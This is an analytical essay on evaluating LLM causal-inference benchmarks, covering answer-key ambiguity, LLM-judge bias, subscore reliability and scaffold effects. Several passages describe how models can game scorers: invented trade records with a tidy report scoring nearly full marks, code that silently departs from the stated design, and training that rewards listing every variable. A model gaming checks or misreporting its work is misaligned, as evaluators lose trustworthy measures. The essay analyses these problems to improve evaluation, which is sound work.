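There are reasons to be cautious about the 74.9%. Zhang and colleagues chose the rules for excusing mismatches after reading the verdicts, though before they knew which model had written each design or how its code had performed. They also re-examined every mismatch that survived the earlier reviews but only a random fifth of the matches, which tends to raise the pass rate.

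The effect of this imbalance is probably small. Zhang and colleagues rechecked 123 matches and found three wrong. At the same rate, the 491 matches they didn't recheck would contain about 12 more mistakes. If each mistake caused a different design to fail, 128 designs (68%) would still pass. Zhang and colleagues don't base any claim on the exact pass rate.

Some of the missing information may have been lost in edits meant to keep the briefs from giving away the answer. Before the main study, Zhang and colleagues found that 21 of the 23 briefs stated arguments for the design, or results from the source paper, as background facts, so they rewrote those briefs. A brief that reveals less of the answer tests reasoning better, but it can also allow more than one answer.

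### Who wrote and checked the references?

The Claude agents that helped write CausalVerify's reference designs and conventions also built the synthetic twins, judged the models' designs and reviewed the disputed references. The human authors set the rules and approved the work in batches, but no independent experts wrote or checked the reference designs.

Three errors got through the early stages. One reference contained leftover draft text, which also reached the models' prompts, so Zhang and colleagues excluded that paper's designs from the results. One brief described a companion study instead of the intended one, and they rewrote it. For a third paper, the archived document was a later replication of the original, and they stopped scoring an affected field. They deserve credit for disclosing these errors, but with three in 23 papers, a fresh reader would probably find others.

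Using Claude agents as judges could also favour Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest pass rate for its designs, 95%, and Qwen3 the lowest, 42%. Even with the models' names hidden from the judges, a Claude model may tend to describe a comparison group in the way that a Claude agent expects. Zhang and colleagues therefore avoid ranking the models on their designs. The recheck of 123 matches doesn't resolve the problem, because agents that share a bias can agree with one another almost perfectly.

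Zhang and colleagues ran two audits with human annotators who couldn't see the automated labels. Neither covers the reference designs in the paired test.

One audit concerns a separate collection of 259 economics papers. Four language models voted on each paper's method, and three of them also voted on the direction of its effect. A person then labelled 30 of the papers from the original documents.

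| | Method | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Papers where the models had agreed on a label | 25 | 21 |
| Papers where the person gave the same label | 18 (72%) | 10 (48%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the method labels, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 29% of papers, so 72% agreement is reasonably good. The direction labels are much weaker. In 9 of the 11 disagreements about direction, the models' label was "unclear" and the person's wasn't, so they seldom gave opposite directions.

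The audit deliberately included many difficult papers, so agreement would probably be higher in a random sample. The safest method labels were those that at least three of the four models supported. The person agreed with all 9 of these, but with only 9 of the 16 that just two models supported.

The other audit checked the code test, where a Claude model reads each program's output and picks out the estimated effect. A person checked 50 outputs, most of them difficult cases, and found an effect to compare in 44. The person and the Claude model chose the same number in 40 cases and reached the same pass-or-fail result in 39. All the disagreements were in event studies, which often report several effects for different periods. This is fairly strong support for the way the code test extracts its numbers.

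Sawarni and colleagues also used AI to draft the notes on each study and the column descriptions, and to generate the code for the reference estimates. The designs do have a human origin, since they come from published studies and textbooks. But Sawarni and colleagues don't report how often independent experts would fill in the form the same way.

### How often do experts agree?

Experts might often disagree. Zhang and colleagues argue that a real paper rarely has a single correct answer, citing three projects in which many researchers separately analysed the same data.

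In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction. Estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost three times the odds. The teams used 21 different combinations of controls, so at least 20 of the 29 would have failed if an answer key had required an exact list. Sawarni and colleagues' rule for controls is more lenient because it leaves harmless variables optional.

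Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans in exactly the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably for some hypotheses.

The largest of the three projects is the closest to a benchmark. In *Investigating the Analytical Robustness of the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues chose one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers reanalyse the data for each claim. About 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result to within 0.05 standard deviations, and 57% matched to within 0.2. An evaluator who used the original results as an answer key with the narrower tolerance would therefore have marked most of these expert reanalyses wrong. The researchers reached the same conclusion as the original study 74% of the time and the opposite conclusion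 2% of the time.

This doesn't mean that models' wrong answers are usually valid alternatives. Some of the experts presumably made mistakes. The projects also gave researchers more freedom than a good benchmark question does. The Michigan question, for instance, specifies both elections and describes the compliers, which rules out many analyses that a vaguer question would allow. Many of the disagreements in these projects were also about statistical modelling rather than the choice between an instrument and a cutoff.

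The projects suggest that 100% is an unrealistic target. If an expert matched the key 95% of the time on each of Sawarni and colleagues' six checks, and the disagreements were independent, the expert would pass all six on only 74% of the questions. Nobody seems to have published experts' scores on CausalReasoningBenchmark, so it is hard to judge how far GPT-5.3's 37.9% is from good human performance. Asking a few economists and political scientists to answer even 30 of the questions would be very informative.

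One study can support more than one design. Three of the benchmark's source papers appear under two designs each, including Coppock and Green's study of voting habits. Another is a 2017 study by Caughey, Warshaw and Xu of how party control affects state policy, which supplies two difference-in-differences questions and one regression discontinuity question. An analyst could compare states where one party barely won with states where it barely lost, or compare changes in policy after control switched. Both designs are sensible, although they estimate effects for different groups of states. A model can identify the design in the answer key only if the question or the data makes it clear.

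### Better answer keys

Accepting several answers would help with questions like these. If a key contains several complete specifications, a model should pass when its answer satisfies every check for at least one of them. It shouldn't pass by combining the design from one with the causal quantity from another, because the result might make no sense. Each specification also needs its own reference estimate, since a different design may measure the effect for different people.

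The same approach works for controls. In the earlier example about tutoring, an analyst could adjust for either the school budget or parents' income. With M₁ and M₂ as the two sufficient sets, C as the model's controls and B as the bad ones, the rule would be

(M₁ ⊆ C or M₂ ⊆ C) and C ∩ B = ∅

Writing several good specifications for every question would take a lot of expert time. Equivalence rules would take less, because one rule can cover many questions. For a sharp regression discontinuity, an evaluator could accept both CATE and LATE. For a fuzzy one, it could accept LATE and CLATE but not CATE, because the average effect for compliers can differ there from the average for everyone. Replacing the labels with two entries would be better still, one for whose effect the model is estimating (everyone, the treated or compliers) and one for any restriction, such as "at the cutoff".

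Zhang and colleagues already use a rule of this kind. They count a design as a match if its label differs from the reference's but its estimating equation has the same form. They also require the judges to base equivalence on how an analysis is constructed, not on whether it seems reasonable. This restriction is sensible because language models are good at making almost any analysis sound reasonable.

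A rule for accepting equivalent answers still has to reflect the purpose of each entry in the key. One question in the second version of Sawarni and colleagues' results concerned peasant unrest in Imperial Russia. The key gave historical religious polarisation as the instrument, but GPT-5.3 named a column of fitted values, the predictions of unrest from the first stage of the original analysis. If those predictions came from the same sample and controls, using them as the instrument would give exactly the same estimate as two-stage least squares.

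A rule based only on the estimate would therefore accept the model's answer, but I think Sawarni and colleagues were right to reject it. Naming an instrument is meant to show readers where the comparison comes from, so that they can judge whether religious polarisation might have affected the outcome in some other way. A column of predictions doesn't help them do that.

Some entries have no single right answer given what the model has seen, and an evaluator should mark them as undetermined. Zhang and colleagues' two checks, on the source paper and on the brief, are a good basis for this, but benchmark builders should apply them before testing any models. Several experts could read only the brief and fill in the form independently. Entries they agreed on would count towards the score. For the rest, the builders could add the missing information or record the model's answer without scoring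 it. Experts would probably have disagreed about the IHDP design, for example, which would have alerted the builders to the missing sentence before it affected 24 questions.

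## What mistakes can be made in reading the separate scores?

Even if experts agreed on every answer in the keys, each score would describe performance on only one set of questions under one set of test conditions. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model understands instrumental variables.

### Small numbers and shared studies

The earlier interval of 20% to 57% for GPT-5.3's full score on instruments (8 of 22 questions) is a 95% Wilson interval. With p as the share correct, n as the number of questions and z = 1.96, its ends are

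( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar 16% to 56% here, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. The benchmark has only one randomised trial question, and GPT-5.3 got it right. The familiar formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 21% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks.

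Comparisons between designs are even less certain. GPT-5.3 got 60% of the difference-in-differences specifications fully right, 23 percentage points more than for instrumental variables, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from about zero to 47 points.

These calculations treat every question as a separate test, but questions about the same study tend to be right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction. If s is the score on a question, s̄ the average score and c a cluster of related questions, then

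SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

The added term is positive when answers within a cluster tend to agree. The 67 difference-in-differences questions use only 37 datasets. If no dataset had more than two questions and the two answers always agreed, the standard error of the 60% score would rise from 6.0 to 8.3 points. The interval for the gap between the two designs would then include zero.

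Questions with different datasets can still come from the same study, so their errors may not be independent. The 40 conditional exogeneity questions have 40 datasets, but all 24 of GPT-5.3's wrong designs come from the study of home visits to infants. If that study supplied exactly those 24 questions, clustering by study would raise the standard error of the 40% design score from 8 points to 25. The resulting interval would run from below zero, which is impossible for this score, to 88%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows that clustered intervals are also unreliable in small samples. It is more informative to say that the model misread one study and chose the right design for the other 16 questions.

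Repeating a test many times causes the same problem. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests strategic reasoning in games, also calculates intervals by resampling whole groups of similar trials instead of treating each trial as independent. For individual models, this made the intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide.

In CausalVerify's main study, 187 designs with 20 datasets each give 3,740 results, but these come from only 22 papers and nine models. Zhang and colleagues found that programs ran on 47.9% of datasets when reviewers had accepted the design and 25.5% when they had rejected it. The interval for this 22-point difference is 4 to 40 points after allowing for shared papers, and −13 to 51 after also allowing for shared models. So we can't tell from these results whether a good design makes working code more likely with other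 models and papers.

### One misunderstanding, several failed checks

Counting failed checks can make one weakness look like several. In the question about siblings, GPT-5.3 failed at least three checks because it overlooked one instrument. A model that named the wrong outcome, mislabelled the causal quantity and added a bad control would also fail three checks, but its developers would have three separate problems to fix.

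Sawarni and colleagues call controls the most error-prone part of GPT-5.3's specifications. Some of those errors probably came from choosing the wrong design. Their percentages imply that, of the 28 failed specifications for conditional exogeneity, 24 had the wrong design and about 20 had the wrong controls, so at least 16 had both. A model that treats the home visits as randomly assigned has no reason to list 25 controls. Teaching it more about confounders might not help if it still treats the assignment as random.

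Linked entries can also give a model undeserved credit. In the made-up mailing, the reference requires no controls, but analysis B needs them because it compares voters with non-voters. If B lists none, it still passes the check on controls. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring with rubrics, describes this as a general problem with adding up criteria when some are prerequisites for others.

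A test of the other entries could give every model the correct design and ask it to fill in the rest. Mistakes in the controls then couldn't result from choosing the wrong design. This would be better than scoring the other entries only when a model gets the design right, because each model would then be scored on a different set of questions, and one that recognised only the easiest designs might look excellent at the details.

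### When does a part score add information?

A reader might wrongly conclude from a model's separate scores that it is good at choosing designs but bad at choosing controls. Exam boards face the same problem when they report a student's marks in each subject alongside a total. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes guidelines for deciding which of these "subscores" are worth reporting.

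Haberman's method assumes that every observed score contains some luck. A student's true subscore is the average they would get over many equivalent tests. The method compares how well the observed subscore and the observed total each predict the true subscore. If the total predicts it better, the observed subscore adds nothing.

The measure of success is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which is how much smaller the squared errors are than if one predicted the average for everybody. Write s for the true subscore, x for the true total, X for the observed total and ρ for a correlation. Then

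PRMSE from the subscore = reliability of the subscore

PRMSE from the total = ρ²(s, x) × ρ²(x, X)

Reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent tests, and ρ²(x, X) is the reliability of the total.

Suppose a benchmark's score for controls has a reliability of 0.70 and its total score has a reliability of 0.90. The control score then explains 70% of the variance in models' true control scores. If true control scores and true totals have a correlation of 0.95 across models, the total explains 81% of that variance (0.95² × 0.90 = 0.81), so it would predict a model's skill with controls better than the control score does. If the correlation were 0.80, the total would explain only 58%, and the control score would be worth reporting.

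Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply the method to a test for trainee teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | Does the subscore add value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

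This result is fairly typical. In a survey of 25 tests, 16 had no subscore that added value. Simulations suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores, corrected for unreliability, below about 0.85.

Acting on unreliable subscores leads to bad decisions. Sinharay and colleagues split part of the teachers' test into three roughly equivalent forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On one form, 373 people did well in science and poorly in mathematics. On each of the other two forms, only about half of these people scored higher in science than in mathematics.

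Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut:

value added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 r₁ − 0.67 r₂

Here r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for unreliability. A ratio above 1 means that the subscore adds value. With a reliability of 0.8, for example, this requires r₂ to be below about 0.83. The shortcut gave the same decision as Haberman's method for all 12 subscores in their worked example.

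Subscores are also common in AI evaluation, with 363 of the 454 entries in the data behind *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, reporting scores for parts of the test. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why such scores need to be somewhat independent of one another. Results on a mathematics benchmark would be poor evidence of a specifically mathematical ability if they were no more closely related to results on another mathematics benchmark than to results on a history quiz.

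Models' scores on different benchmarks often rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) examined 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers eight subject areas. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers, compared with 3.1% by chance in simulations with a single underlying ability. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't justify claims about distinct abilities, though they can't rule out small differences.

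Nobody seems to have applied Haberman's method to the causal benchmarks, and the published results cover too few models to support it. The method needs many test-takers, but Sawarni and colleagues report one model, and only four models have separate CauSciBench scores on real studies. Across those four, the correlation between method and control scores is 0.63, with a 95% interval from about −0.84 to 0.99. Anyone applying the method to more data should still check whether the apparent added value is statistically significant, as Sinharay (2019) recommends in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*.

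The causal benchmarks would also need a modified version of the method, because the standard calculation assumes that chance errors in different subscores are unrelated. An exam question usually counts towards one subscore, but every question in CausalReasoningBenchmark counts towards all six checks, so one confusing question can lower several scores at once. The standard calculation would treat these shared errors as evidence of a link between the skills.

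A check can also depend on skills other than the one it is named for. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) describes a social bias test in which a question about a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi also requires the model to keep track of who is who. In the sibling study, the instrument is a column called "closest". A model that knows what makes a valid instrument could still miss it by misunderstanding the column name.

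The separate checks are still useful for examining a single analysis. If a model controls for turnout in an election held after the outcome, its analysis has a bad control, regardless of how control scores correlate with total scores. Haberman's test matters when someone treats the scores as a profile of the model's abilities.

### Judges and overall impressions

When a language model or a person reads a whole answer, their judgement of the design may affect their score for the controls. Teachers call it the halo effect when a good general impression raises the marks for every part. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes the same tendency in language models that judge several criteria together. A program that compares column names avoids this problem because it checks the controls independently of the design.

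*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured how much a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria judged alongside it. The model Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria together. The two methods gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria, but they matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Random variation explains little of this difference, because repeating the same task gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. Changing the order of the criteria could also change a verdict.

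The obvious remedy for the halo effect is to judge each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 2,377 student essays. Using a separate call for each part halved the halo effect in one test. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was worse in the models than in trained people, so replacing the models with human judges wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

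Sunkavalli also found that the models' average marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, even though all the models agreed about equally well with people on which essays were better. A study design's mark may therefore depend heavily on the judge, so evaluators shouldn't compare marks from different judges without calibrating them first.

### When the code doesn't follow the plan

A model can submit a correct specification and then run a different analysis. For the made-up mailing, it might name the letter as the instrument but write code for an ordinary regression of later voting on earlier voting. The specification would pass every check, and the estimate might be close to analysis B's 0.11, which lies inside the reference interval. Both scores would then look good, although the model never carried out the design it described.

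Sawarni and colleagues compare the specification with one reference and the estimate with another, but they don't compare the specification with the code. There seem to be no published figures on how often models' causal analyses depart from their own stated designs. Alizadeh and colleagues found a related problem in published research by people, where a study's methods section left out important choices that were in its code.

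CausalVerify's keyword check is a poor guide to individual analyses, and it doesn't identify the more accurate models either. Zhang and colleagues ranked seven models by how often the check found the true direction of the effect in their text, and again by how often their code gave a correct estimate. The rank correlation between the two was −0.20 to 0.10, depending on the keyword method. How often a model's code ran had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how often it gave a correct estimate.

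*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case from outside causal inference. It audited ComtradeBench, in which models collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. (Yonghong Zhang also led the work on CausalVerify.) The original scorer checked the format of the submission and the model's report about it, but not whether the records were real. Invented records with a consistent report scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. Correct records with a contradictory report lost 0.398.

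An evaluator could test whether the code uses the columns in the specification by shuffling one of them and rerunning the code. If the model uses the letter as its instrument, shuffling the letter column should make the estimate much less precise. If the estimate doesn't change, the code probably ignores that column. The same test would reveal controls that a model lists but never includes. It could miss code that uses the right column in the wrong way.

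### Naming a design without defending it

In CausalReasoningBenchmark, a model can pass the design check without defending its assumptions. CausalVerify's form has a field for assumptions, but a mismatch there doesn't by itself fail the design.

In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the checking of assumptions in published difference-in-differences studies. Their system, ARGUS, covers eleven points, including parallel trends, early reactions to a policy, spillovers between places and other policies introduced at the same time. For each point, its rubric gives the assumption, what should be observable if it holds, and the evidence a credible paper would report. A program searches the paper for relevant passages, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. If none remain,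 ARGUS returns "unknown". Otherwise, the model judges whether the evidence is adequate.

ARGUS was tested on a short artificial study that had good evidence on all eleven points, with one flaw introduced at a time. ARGUS found 8 of the 11 flaws, while a keyword search found 2. The keyword search did badly because weak studies use the same vocabulary as strong ones. An evaluator who searched a model's design for the words "exclusion restriction" would have the same problem.

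An early version of the test gave a perfect detection rate, but only because the planted flaws contained the phrases the detector searched for. In the corrected test, ARGUS missed three of the 11 flaws. All three were cases of deleted evidence, where its search found nothing relevant and it returned "unknown". GPT-4o, the model behind ARGUS, found all 11 when it read the full study separately for each point. In a larger test, ARGUS caught 89% of flaws that the text described but only 45% of those created by deleting evidence.

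A high detection rate can also mean that a judge flags almost everything. With Claude Opus 4.8, ARGUS detected all 22 described flaws in the larger test. But in 18 of those cases, it also rated the same point as a medium or high risk in the version without the flaw.

Real papers were harder for ARGUS, which answered "unknown" about 40% of the time on 26 economics papers. Two people independently assessed five of these papers, agreed on 45 of the 54 points they both rated, and then settled their differences. ARGUS rated 33 of the 55 points in those five papers. It rated the risk higher than the people did on 25 of those 33 and never rated it lower.

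Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that ARGUS often treated a failed search as missing evidence. A rule that lowered those ratings raised exact agreement from 8 to 25 of the 33 points, but a program that always answered "medium" would have agreed on 26. None of the 26 papers evaluates a climate policy in the narrow sense, such as a carbon price, so it is still unknown how well ARGUS works on the studies it was designed for.

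The pilot suggests that people can agree reasonably well about whether a paper supports its assumptions, and an evaluator could ask them to judge models' designs the same way. The automated audit isn't yet reliable enough to replace them. Even a perfect audit would assess only the reported evidence. For example, a paper can present a convincing test of parallel trends before a policy, but the trends can still diverge afterwards for a reason other than the policy.

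### What the test conditions contribute

A score depends on the software framework, or scaffold, as well as the model. GPT-5.4, for example, got different results in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. In ComtradeBench's original setup, fixed code retried failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

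Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then made the models responsible for these steps and scored the records themselves. Scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models. Both changes were needed. An accurate scorer still gave every model the same result under the original scaffold, because the fixed code performed the steps. The original scorer largely hid the models' real failures.

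They conclude that a score can support a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions the score is supposed to measure. Netflix's oci-agent uses a human-written plan and prepared code, so a good estimate from it is evidence that the whole system works, but not that the language model could have chosen the controls or the estimator.

The scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the second figure is very uncertain. The paper recommends testing models with several scaffolds if the aim is to compare the models themselves.

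Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 with one prompt and one form. The form requires the model to choose one of five designs and includes an entry for an instrument, which may lead a model to look for one. A user who simply asks for the effect of voting gives no such cue, so the model might overlook the letter more often in ordinary use. CausalVerify's strict limits, by contrast, probably make models look worse than they are.

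### Remembered papers

Most of the questions in these benchmarks come from published studies, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the papers in training. Memory can affect some scores more than others. A model might remember that Coppock and Green used a mailing as an instrument without being able to work out why that instrument is valid. In CausalVerify's paired test, memory could help with the design but not with the estimate, since each synthetic twin has its own planted effect.

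A high design score and a low estimate score could mean that a model reasons well but codes badly, or that it has memorised designs and has to work out the rest itself. Changing a fact that the design depends on could distinguish the two. If the question said that the Michigan letters went only to people who had asked for them, the letter would no longer be a good instrument. A model that still chose it would probably be repeating the original study's design or responding to the word "letter".

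### Training on the checks

Developers could also use the separate checks as rewards in training. No published experiments seem to do this with the causal benchmarks, but the scoring rules could reward poor choices of controls. Under Sawarni and colleagues' rule for controls, a model would usually pass by listing every variable fixed before the treatment, because the rule does not penalise harmless extra variables. The model could learn to do this without learning to recognise a confounder. Under InterveneBench's marking scheme, it could even learn to list mediators and colliders.

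Training can also turn a rare scoring mistake into a common one. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of ordinary answers, the average score is only slightly too high. But a model trained on that judge's scores is rewarded for the wrongly accepted answers and can learn to produce more like them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that ignoring the links between criteria can amplify judges' errors in this way. Training with ComtradeBench's original scorer would have rewarded invented records as highly as real ones.

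Giving credit for controls only when the design is right would close one of these loopholes. Developers would also need checks never used in training, such as scrambled columns, questions with altered facts, or people's judgements of how well a model defends its assumptions. If scores rose on the checks used in training but not on the others, the model would probably have learned to pass those checks rather than to design better studies.
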